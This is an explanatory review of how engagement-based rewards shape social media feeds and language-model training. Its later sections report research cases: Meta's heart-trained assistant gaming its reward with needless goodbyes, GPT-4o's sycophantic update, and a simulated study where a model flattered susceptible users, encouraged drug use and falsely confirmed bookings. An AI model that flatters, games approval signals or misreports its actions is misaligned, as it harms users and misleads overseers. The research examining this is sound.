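Take two posts competing for a place in one person's feed, with invented probabilities. Post A is a set of holiday photographs, with a 20% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. Post B is a political taunt, with a 5% chance of a like and a 15% chance of a reply, which would most likely be an angry one. Counting only these two actions,

A = 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.30

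B = 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 5 = 0.775.

The taunt ranks first, although the viewer is four times as likely to like the photographs. Under the 2023 weights, the photographs would have scored 0.64 and the taunt 2.05. Reducing the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 shrank the taunt's lead but didn't change the order. The photographs would rank first only if the reply weight fell below about 0.68, barely more than the weight on a like. A cut that deep would also remove most of the reward for posts that start good conversations.

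The negative weights can also erase B's lead. B leads by 0.475, and 0.475 divided by 43.2 is about 0.011, so the lead disappears if the viewer is 1.1 percentage points more likely to press "not interested" on B than on A. If that chance reaches 1.8% for B, its score drops to zero, which puts it below every post with a positive score.

These are small probabilities compared with a 15% chance of a reply. B would lose its lead if one in thirteen of the people who replied to it also pressed "not interested". The formula can therefore respond strongly to displeasure, but only if people press a button such as "not interested" instead of just replying.

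### The boost for mutual follows

On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals, meaning accounts that follow each other. *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the algorithm had lacked data on mutual follows, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize".

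By 18 August Bier had left the job and, in response to the study of users' values on X, was describing the same change as a remedy for ragebait, material that provokes anger to get a response. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to the ragebait people saw, and that X had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude by giving the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post".

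The published code contains the boost, but at a different size. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X usually gives a predicted reply a weight of 5, and adds 15 when the post is an original post (not a reply or a repost) from a mutual follow. The total of 20 is four times the usual weight. Bier may have meant "plus 15".

In the example, suppose the holiday photographs (A) come from a mutual follow and the taunt (B) from a stranger. A now scores 0.10 + 0.04 × 20 = 0.90 and moves into first place, ahead of B at 0.775. The discount for accounts that the viewer doesn't follow then lowers B to 0.58.

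The boost uses friendship as a stand-in for valence, on the reasonable assumption that people are kinder to friends than to strangers. But the reply predictor still doesn't distinguish friendly replies from hostile ones. If the taunt comes from a cousin whom the viewer follows back, its score rises to 0.025 + 0.15 × 20 = 3.025, four times what it was before the boost. Arguments between strangers keep their full reply weight and drop in the ranking only when friends' posts move above them.

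Bier's account of the problem has better support than the claim that the change fixed it. The account is an admission by someone with access to X's internal data, and it fits what the study of values found about replies. But the study can't show whether the change worked, because its data come from September and October 2024, almost two years earlier. Bier's post did not define ragebait or give any figures behind the estimate. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports no such improvement, but that observation comes from one reporter's feed.

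A tenfold reduction would mean that about nine in ten such posts had disappeared from people's feeds. Friends' posts could conceivably crowd out that many for someone with hundreds of active mutual follows, but someone who follows only celebrities and news outlets has few or no mutual follows and would see little difference. X could settle the question by publishing a randomised comparison of feeds with and without the boost, broken down by the number of mutual follows.

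### Changes from August to December 2026

X has since increased the penalty for "not interested" four times. The weight went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The first two increases were exactly 10% each.

Whether X now gives displeasure more weight depends on the comparison. The weight on likes rose from 0.5 to 0.708, faster than the weight on "not interested", which fell from about 86 to about 79 times the weight of a like. But "not interested" rose from 8.6 to 11.1 times the weight of a reply, assuming an ordinary reply still counts 5. The unchanged total of 20 for a reply to a mutual follow's post suggests that it does. In the example, an extra 0.8 percentage points would now cancel B's lead, down from 1.1 in August.

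On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two more changes to recommendations and presented them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. The December code still gives weight to all three predicted actions.

X has also acted more directly against posts that solicit replies. It pays some users a share of its revenue, and in early 2026 Bier announced that "Replies don't count anymore" towards those payments, as VentureBeat reported. In July, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026), X began using its language model, Grok, to find accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from the revenue-sharing programme.

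X then began to change how it ranks posts. On 19 November it added labels, assigned by Grok, for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but left them switched off at first. Since early December the software has looked up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts each time it builds a feed. According to X's description of the reply label, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." This rule is probably active, but outsiders can't confirm it because the public code doesn't include the last switch that would put it into effect.

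If the label is active, a taunt that ends with "Tell me I'm wrong" could lose its entire reply term and fall from 0.775 to 0.025 under the August weights. The same taunt without the invitation might avoid the label and keep its score, even if the replies were angry. The label would also remove the reply term from a teacher's post that asks colleagues for book suggestions and gets a hundred friendly answers. It detects an intention to provoke replies, which overlaps only partly with making people angry.

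X has also written a rule that comes closer to detecting valence, but has not switched it on. The rule would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post drew more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, or far more clicks on its link than usual. X calls this "negativity". The ratio of reposts to likes, which the weighted sum ignores, is a crude way to infer from behaviour whether engagement is good or bad. An appeal to find a missing child might also draw many reposts and few likes, and the rule would demote it along with the ragebait.

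## What audits of engagement-ranked feeds have found

A published formula shows what a platform rewards, but not what people see or how it affects them. To measure that, researchers compare an engagement-ranked feed with an alternative, most often a chronological feed of the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. These comparisons have measured how ranking affects what people see, what they feel while reading and what they believe. The effects are clearest on what people see and least consistent on what they believe.

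### How Twitter's ranking made readers feel

The most direct evidence on feelings comes from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter that Smitha Milli and colleagues published in 2025. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension hid each person's personalised timeline while it copied the first ten tweets. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and reported, for each tweet, which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

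Tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, more anxious by 0.12 and sadder by 0.09 than chronological tweets did. They also made readers happier, by 0.12. A standard deviation here is the typical spread of ratings among the chronological tweets, so these are modest shifts in the average.

The rise in all four emotions is what we would expect from a valence-blind reward. If the algorithm had selected for pleasant responses, happiness would have risen and the other three would have fallen. Selecting for unpleasant responses would have done the opposite. Selecting for strong responses removes the dull tweets. Suppose that two tweets in ten delight a reader, two enrage them and six produce little reaction. A feed of only the first four raises both average happiness and average anger. The audit can't prove that a valence-blind reward caused the rise,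 because a company that deliberately showed people moving material of every kind would get the same result.

Twitter's ranking made users angrier than a simple list of recent tweets would have. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm would leave users happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test ranking changes for their effect on whether users come back. Of their five main hypotheses, this was the only one that the data did not support. Any pressure that retention puts on a company to keep its users content did not prevent the added anger.

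Anger also rose more than the other emotions. Tweets the algorithm selected expressed 0.47 SD more anger, about twice the increase for anxiety (0.23) or sadness (0.22). Among political tweets, expressed anger rose by 0.75 SD and readers' own anger by 0.37. This fits the newspaper data described earlier, in which readers shared angry articles more and sad ones less.

The tweets chosen by the engagement-ranked feed were 0.24 SD more partisan and 0.24 SD more hostile to the other political side. After reading them, people felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side and slightly better, by 0.08 SD, about their own.

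These findings don't settle whether the ranking served readers badly, because people may want to read things that upset them. Readers' answers about what they wanted are better evidence. They valued the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, and valued its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. The small overall gain presumably came from tweets about other subjects. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline, so engagement rose even though the ranking selected political tweets that readers valued less.

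The audit took a single snapshot of each person's feed, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. But engagement-based ranking also amplified moralised, emotional and toxic political posts in an experiment led by William Brady on the social network Bluesky, which covered the eight weeks around the 2024 US election (Northwestern University, 2026). A redesigned feed reduced that amplification without spoiling people's overall experience.

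### Ranking the same tweets by what readers wanted

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to simulate a different feed. Each participant had rated about twenty tweets. The researchers scored a tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They then kept each participant's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

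Tweets in this stated-preference timeline expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's own timeline, and more happiness, and readers' feelings differed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new timeline did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

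So part of what looks like an algorithm exploiting impulses is a preference that people state when asked. In earlier research on Facebook, by contrast, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate than other kinds of group loyalty.

The simulation chose from a very small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Readers might welcome civil tweets from political opponents if the pool contained more of them. Because there were only three possible scores, many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties by whether a tweet expressed hostility to the other side, instead of at random, the timeline contained much less hostility without adding tweets from the reader's own side.

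### Values and replies on X

In the study of X mentioned earlier, Epstein and colleagues examined whether the feed reflects what its users care about. The 715 participants filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A browser extension collected their For You feeds and the posts available from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements then identified the values each post expressed.

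The researchers estimated how much expressing a given value changed the likelihood that a followed account's post would reach the For You feed. They found that X favoured posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature. They also measured the correlation between each person's ranking of the 19 values and the ranking implied by the feed, where 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are reversed.

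People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The values that X amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values. This correlation is weak, but a feed that selects from accounts people have chosen would be expected to produce a positive one.

| What the researchers compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
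|---|---|---|
| Values that X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts that users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values, so a feed that learned only from these would probably have matched those values too. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overgeneralizes when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, which was true only of replies, and on average only among Democrats.

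Epstein and colleagues suggest that the heavy weight on replies explains the mismatch, and that the mismatch is worse for Democrats because the posts they reply to clash more with their values. Members of the team call the weight on replies "the smoking gun" in *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a popular account in Fast Company Middle East, but the paper says the mechanism still needs a causal test. The paper's engagement data covered 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the figures for replies are based on about 65 replies, divided between two parties.

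An alternative explanation for the party gap is that X promotes whatever is widely popular. Across the whole platform, the posts that drew the most likes, reposts and replies tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, so Democrats would see more posts that clash with their values even if they never replied to anyone. Epstein told 404 Media that the gap might come from the amount of right-wing material on X or from a difference in how partisans react, and declined to speculate further. The gap itself is better established than its cause. In a replication, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

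People may want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who ranks tradition low, for example, may still want to know what traditionalists are saying. The study did not measure felt valence or welfare. Unlike the study by Milli and colleagues, it also did not ask people whether they wanted the individual posts.

Nikita Bier responded that the study's account of replies was "no longer true" because of the boost for mutual follows. Much of the mismatch could remain despite that boost, since the study found the mismatch among posts from all the accounts people follow, including those that don't follow them back.

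### When the most active readers set the ranking

Audits of real platforms can't vary the ranking formula. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site where they could, which they describe in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Each visitor saw ten articles about one event, two from each of five positions between strongly left and strongly right. The visitor clicked on one and then said whether they would like or share it on social media.

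In a preliminary test, 432 people saw articles in random order. They tended to click on articles that matched their own position. About half of those with strong left-wing or right-wing views then liked or shared the article, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and centrists.

In the main experiment, with 1,534 people, the researchers ranked articles by popularity under two sets of rules. Under the neutral rules, each click added one point to an article and everyone saw the same ranking. Under the other rules, a like or share added another 100 points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each had their own ranking, which only their group could change.

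The bonus gives some readers more influence than others. A reader who likes or shares half of what they click on adds 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 points per click on average. One who does so 35% of the time adds 36. The first reader therefore has about 40% more influence on what the next visitor sees, whereas the neutral rules would give both readers equal influence.

With the bonus and separate rankings, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme articles from their own side, and 15% to 20% less often on centrist ones. In the right-wing readers' list, strongly right-wing articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2, while centrist articles fell from 2.4 to 5.5. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly.

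The ranking moved towards the extremes because it learned most from the people who responded most. This failure differs from mistaking anger for approval, since a like is a positive signal and the readers who pressed it may have sincerely approved of what they read. Telling good responses from bad ones would therefore not correct it.

D'Ignazi and colleagues changed the bonus and the personalisation together, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. In their simulations, both mattered, and personalisation mattered more. People on the site had to choose a political article, whereas on a real feed they could scroll past to something else. The experiment measured what people read, not whether it changed their minds.

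### Whether the feed changes what people believe

In the best-known experiments on feed ranking and political attitudes, academics working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users during the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Others removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the effects on polarisation and other political attitudes as null in each case. The chronological feed did change the political content people saw and reduced how much they used the platforms, so that intervention was strong enough to have measurable effects.

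These results are consistent with the audit of Twitter. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt about their opponents just after reading a particular tweet, while the Meta researchers measured general attitudes up to three months after the change. A tweet can worsen someone's view of the other party for a few minutes without having a lasting effect, particularly if they have held that view for decades.

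A later experiment on X suggests another reason for Meta's null result. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off, which the Meta experiment had not done.

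Posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes and 722 comments, compared with 2,781 and 145 in the chronological feed. Both feeds had roughly one comment for every 18 or 19 likes, so by this crude measure X was selecting for large responses rather than for arguments specifically. News outlets supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one. Entertainment, political activists and conservative posts all had larger shares in the algorithmic feed.

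Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. Neither change affected well-being, party identification or affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

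Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to whom people follow. Users who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, so they still saw much of the same material. If this explanation is right, Meta's researchers removed the algorithm after it had already influenced whom people followed. Chronological feeds would then still reflect earlier ranking, and audits that use them as a baseline may understate ranking's effects.

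The finding about beliefs rests on the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed. They had actively chosen it, and such people may react to an algorithm differently from others. The experiment also compared two whole feeds. The algorithmic one included posts from strangers and far less news, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding strong responses caused the shift in opinion.

More targeted changes to feeds have shifted polarisation slightly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports one such change, which moved hostile partisan posts up or down the feed on X. In a longer test, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives that favoured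 constructive posts, posts that appealed to both parties, or reliable news.

Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the change was equivalent to undoing two or three years of polarisation. It was small relative to the differences between people, at 0.03 SD, and only just statistically significant. The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes, and three of them changed.

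People used Facebook and Reddit slightly less under the alternative rankings but X slightly more, by about 19 seconds a day, so at least on X the platform's own ranking did not hold their attention better. The alternatives evidently made people a little less hostile to their opponents, but people's experience of the platforms became slightly worse and their well-being did not change.

All of these field experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people, or a small fraction of a platform's users, while everyone else's stayed the same, so people who write posts still had the same audience and the same reasons to please or provoke it. Stray and colleagues expect polarisation to fall more if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because writers would then adapt to the new rewards, but only a platform could test this.

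## Training language models on thumbs-up and heart reactions

Chatbot buttons avoid the main problem with replies on social media, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down clearly shows whether the user's response is positive or negative. Users also press them for free, whereas companies have to pay people to compare answers. But models trained on these buttons have flattered users, ended conversations too early and, in simulations, lied. People sometimes approve of an answer when they first read it, even though it is bad for them.

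### From button presses to training

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Meta trained its general assistant, Meta AI, to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts users could leave by holding a finger on a response. Meta AI is separate from the company's character chatbots.

Researchers labelled each response in conversation logs 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. They used a million labelled examples to train a classifier that predicts the probability of a heart from a response and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Because the classifier can score answers that no user has seen, it can serve as a reward model. The assistant then wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

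Developers usually combine predicted approval with other rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things its rewards take into account. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

total reward = main reward + w × P(thumbs-up).

Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and has a predicted 0.3 chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.7. Their totals are

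candid = 0.8 + 0.3w

flattering = 0.6 + 0.7w.

With w = 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.86 to 0.74. The two tie at w = 0.5, and above that weight the flattering answer wins. The weight at which they tie is the candid answer's lead on the main reward (0.2) divided by the flattering answer's lead on predicted approval (0.4), so it varies from question to question. If the candid answer led by only 0.02 on the main reward, the flattering answer would win at any weight above 0.05. A weight that is safe for arithmetic may be too high for personal advice, where correctness is harder to score.

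Meta gave the helpfulness, safety and Love rewards separate sets of prompts and set how much each counted in training, rather than adding up scores for each answer in this way. The weights still determined how much helpfulness the assistant lost in exchange for hearts.

### Learning directly from good and bad labels

Developers can also train on button presses without a separate reward model. Many methods need a choice between two answers to the same question, but a user who presses thumbs-up has usually seen only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for such unpaired labels. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

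KTO compares the model in training with the version it started from. For each labelled answer it computes

r = log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer),

so an answer that has become twice as likely has r ≈ 0.69. The reference point, z, estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from its old version. The value of the answer is then

a × σ(β(r − z)) if the label is good

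b × σ(β(z − r)) if the label is bad,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the same S-shaped curve that reward models use, β sets how quickly the value levels off, and a and b are weights. Training raises the total value, which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. A crude change that raises r for good answers by shifting the model's whole style also raises z, which cancels the gain. The model makes progress only by picking up what distinguishes the good answers.

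Because the curve flattens at both ends, examples that are already very easy or very hard for the model have little effect on KTO training. When β(r − z) is 4 or −4, an example has about a fourteenth of the influence it has at 0. This gives some protection against mislabelled answers, but it can also keep the model from learning from examples that are difficult but correct.

The weights compensate for unequal numbers of labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the good labels together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. If there is one good label for every ten bad ones, each good label should therefore get 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of responses. It still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model after the researchers discarded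 90% of the good examples. These experiments used existing comparison data split into good and bad labels, not button presses from a live product.

Han and colleagues ran a similar check on reward models. Training on unpaired labels, with one answer per question, reduced accuracy at ranking answers by only about 3% compared with training on pairs.

When people disagree about the same answers, KTO with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this conflicts with many theories of fairness. If most people who press a button prefer flattery, KTO will also train the model to flatter more.

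### What the buttons leave out

Users left hearts on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. At that rate, the 100,000 hearts in the training data would have come from around 100 million messages. The classifier learned from the same label, 0, for every message without a heart, whether the user was pleased, bored, misled or furious.

A heart has no negative counterpart, so a response that enraged a user counts the same as one that satisfied a user who didn't react. This makes the reward partly valence-blind. A thumbs-down button would identify some of the responses that angered users, but most users would still press nothing. Developers can try to correct for the missing feedback, but they need some evidence about what the silent users thought.

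Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the AI, and that people often left them when saying goodbye. Users rarely gave a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the classifier sometimes scored appropriate refusals too low. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

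Timing is a further limitation, since the logged label stays positive even if the business plan later fails.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted whether people would keep using the assistant. New users who left hearts were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after their first day, even after the researchers controlled for first-day usage. Leaving a thumbs-up was also associated with staying, but less strongly, and leaving a thumbs-down was associated with not staying. This does not show that earning more hearts would make people stay, since people who already like an assistant may be more likely both to leave hearts and to keep using it.

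The researchers trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Responses containing "bye" |
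|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The largest weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%, or 280 more per million prompts. The 9.7% rise from the smaller weight is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 19%. The version with the largest weight lost 16% of its helpfulness score, although according to the paper's introduction the gains came while maintaining helpfulness and safety.

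The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers read high-scoring answers and found a lot of warmth and many farewells. They concluded that the classifier was poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

The farewells were a case of reward hacking. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, presumably because people leave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training on hearts taught the model to say goodbye more often. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. A reward for further messages would have encouraged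 longer conversations instead, but neither reward depends on whether the user got what they came for.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. That might stop the misplaced goodbyes, since they are obviously unhelpful. It would be less effective against pleasant falsehoods that the helpfulness model also scores highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

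OpenAI had a more serious version of the problem with GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

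The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The business-plan example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose a developer adds two rewards, each with a weight of 0.3, that both score the flattering answer 0.4 higher than the candid one. Either reward alone shifts the comparison by 0.12 towards the flattering answer, which is less than the candid answer's lead of 0.2. Together they shift it by 0.24, so the flattering answer wins.

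OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases tested for sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called that decision wrong.

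The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between answers and patterns of use. This was a weakness, because a model that learns to win approval at the user's expense will score better on a test that measures approval.

The shorter of OpenAI's two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the longer one, OpenAI is more cautious about the cause. It says that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift, and describes this as an early assessment. It also says that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Neither explanation compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data, so the episode doesn't show how much that data contributed to the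 sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, test for sycophancy before releases, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good.

### Simulated users and targeted manipulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They labelled the best-rated conversations good and the worst-rated ones bad, trained the model on them with KTO, then collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

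The researchers chose four settings where they expected trouble. In one, users described temptations such as drugs or violence and rewarded the model for encouraging them. The trained model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction to take "a small hit" before a critic's visit. In another, users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, and the model learned to leave out the risks. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

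In the last setting, users asked the model to book trips and restaurants. The booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and they gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to report bookings it had never made. Even a careful user who wanted the truth would have approved, because the false confirmation looked exactly like a real one, so this failure does not depend on users liking flattery.

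These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. But most people would not reward encouragement to use heroin, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users could be influenced to reward harmful behaviour. The model received a short memory of each user, including character traits. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and to give the rest sensible advice. Given nearly identical messages from a man who had shouted at his staff and his wife, the model helped him manage his anger when his profile described him as independent, but told him that his family was to blame when it described him as gullible.

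An example with invented numbers shows why training favours flattering only susceptible users. Suppose these users make up 2% of the total and approve of flattering answers 90% of the time and candid ones 30%, while everyone else approves of flattering answers 20% of the time and candid ones 70%. A model that is candid with everyone gets approval 69.2% of the time, and one that flatters everyone gets it 21.4% of the time. A model that flatters only the susceptible users gets it 70.4% of the time. That is just 1.2 percentage points better than being candid with everyone, but training will favour it if the model can tell the users apart. A company would see a slight improvement in its average rating.

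Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as it had before training. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the setting about temptations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

The experiments show what training on such feedback can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. The simulated users followed instructions the researchers had written, and the memories made the susceptible users easier to identify than they might be in practice. In follow-up tests with subtler clues, the model was sometimes slightly worse at telling the groups apart.

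### When training amplifies sycophancy

The examples so far leave open when a reward will make a model more sycophantic than it was. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and let A equal 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Ideal training with a penalty for drift changes the probability of each answer according to the rule

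new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward),

where k sets how strongly training pursues the reward. The change in the rate of endorsement is then

Cov(A, e^(k × reward)) / average of e^(k × reward),

with the covariance and the average both taken over the original model's answers. Sycophancy rises exactly when endorsing the false belief goes together with a high value of e^(k × reward). If training is gentle, this reduces to whether endorsing answers earn a higher reward on average than correcting ones. Under stronger training, a few endorsing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to reverse the direction.

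In the business-plan example, suppose the plan is bad, the original model gives the flattering answer 40% of the time, and k = 5. With no weight on thumbs-up data, the flattering answer's reward is 0.2 lower than the candid one's, and training cuts flattery to about 20%. With a weight of 1, the flattering answer's reward is 0.2 higher, and flattery rises to about 64%. The same reward would raise flattery less in a model that already strongly favored the candid answer. If the original model had flattered only 1% of the time, the rate would have risen to just 2.7%.

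Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in rewards back to the people who compare answers. The difference depends on the average log-odds with which they choose an endorsing answer over a correcting one, so endorsement can win most comparisons and still receive the lower reward. Suppose endorsement wins 60% of the time for nine out of ten pairs of answers and 1% of the time for the tenth. It wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction.

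They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because a judge who shares the misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it. Thumbs-up data always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Endorsing responses scored higher on average on about 30–40% of the prompts. The score difference also predicted the effect of generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. Generating more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsing responses had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

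The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original rate, and Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the result of training as little as possible. In the example with a thumbs-up weight of 1, the penalty would be 0.2, and flattery would stay at 40%. The correction does not reduce existing sycophancy, and it requires a reliable way to detect, during training, that a belief is false and that an answer endorses it. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the minimal penalty in a full training run, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

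Evidence from human comparisons suggests that the bias depends heavily on who is judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets and found that people preferred the more agreeable answer only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

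There were exceptions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer had a margin of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries, the margin was −2.3 points. The difference fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

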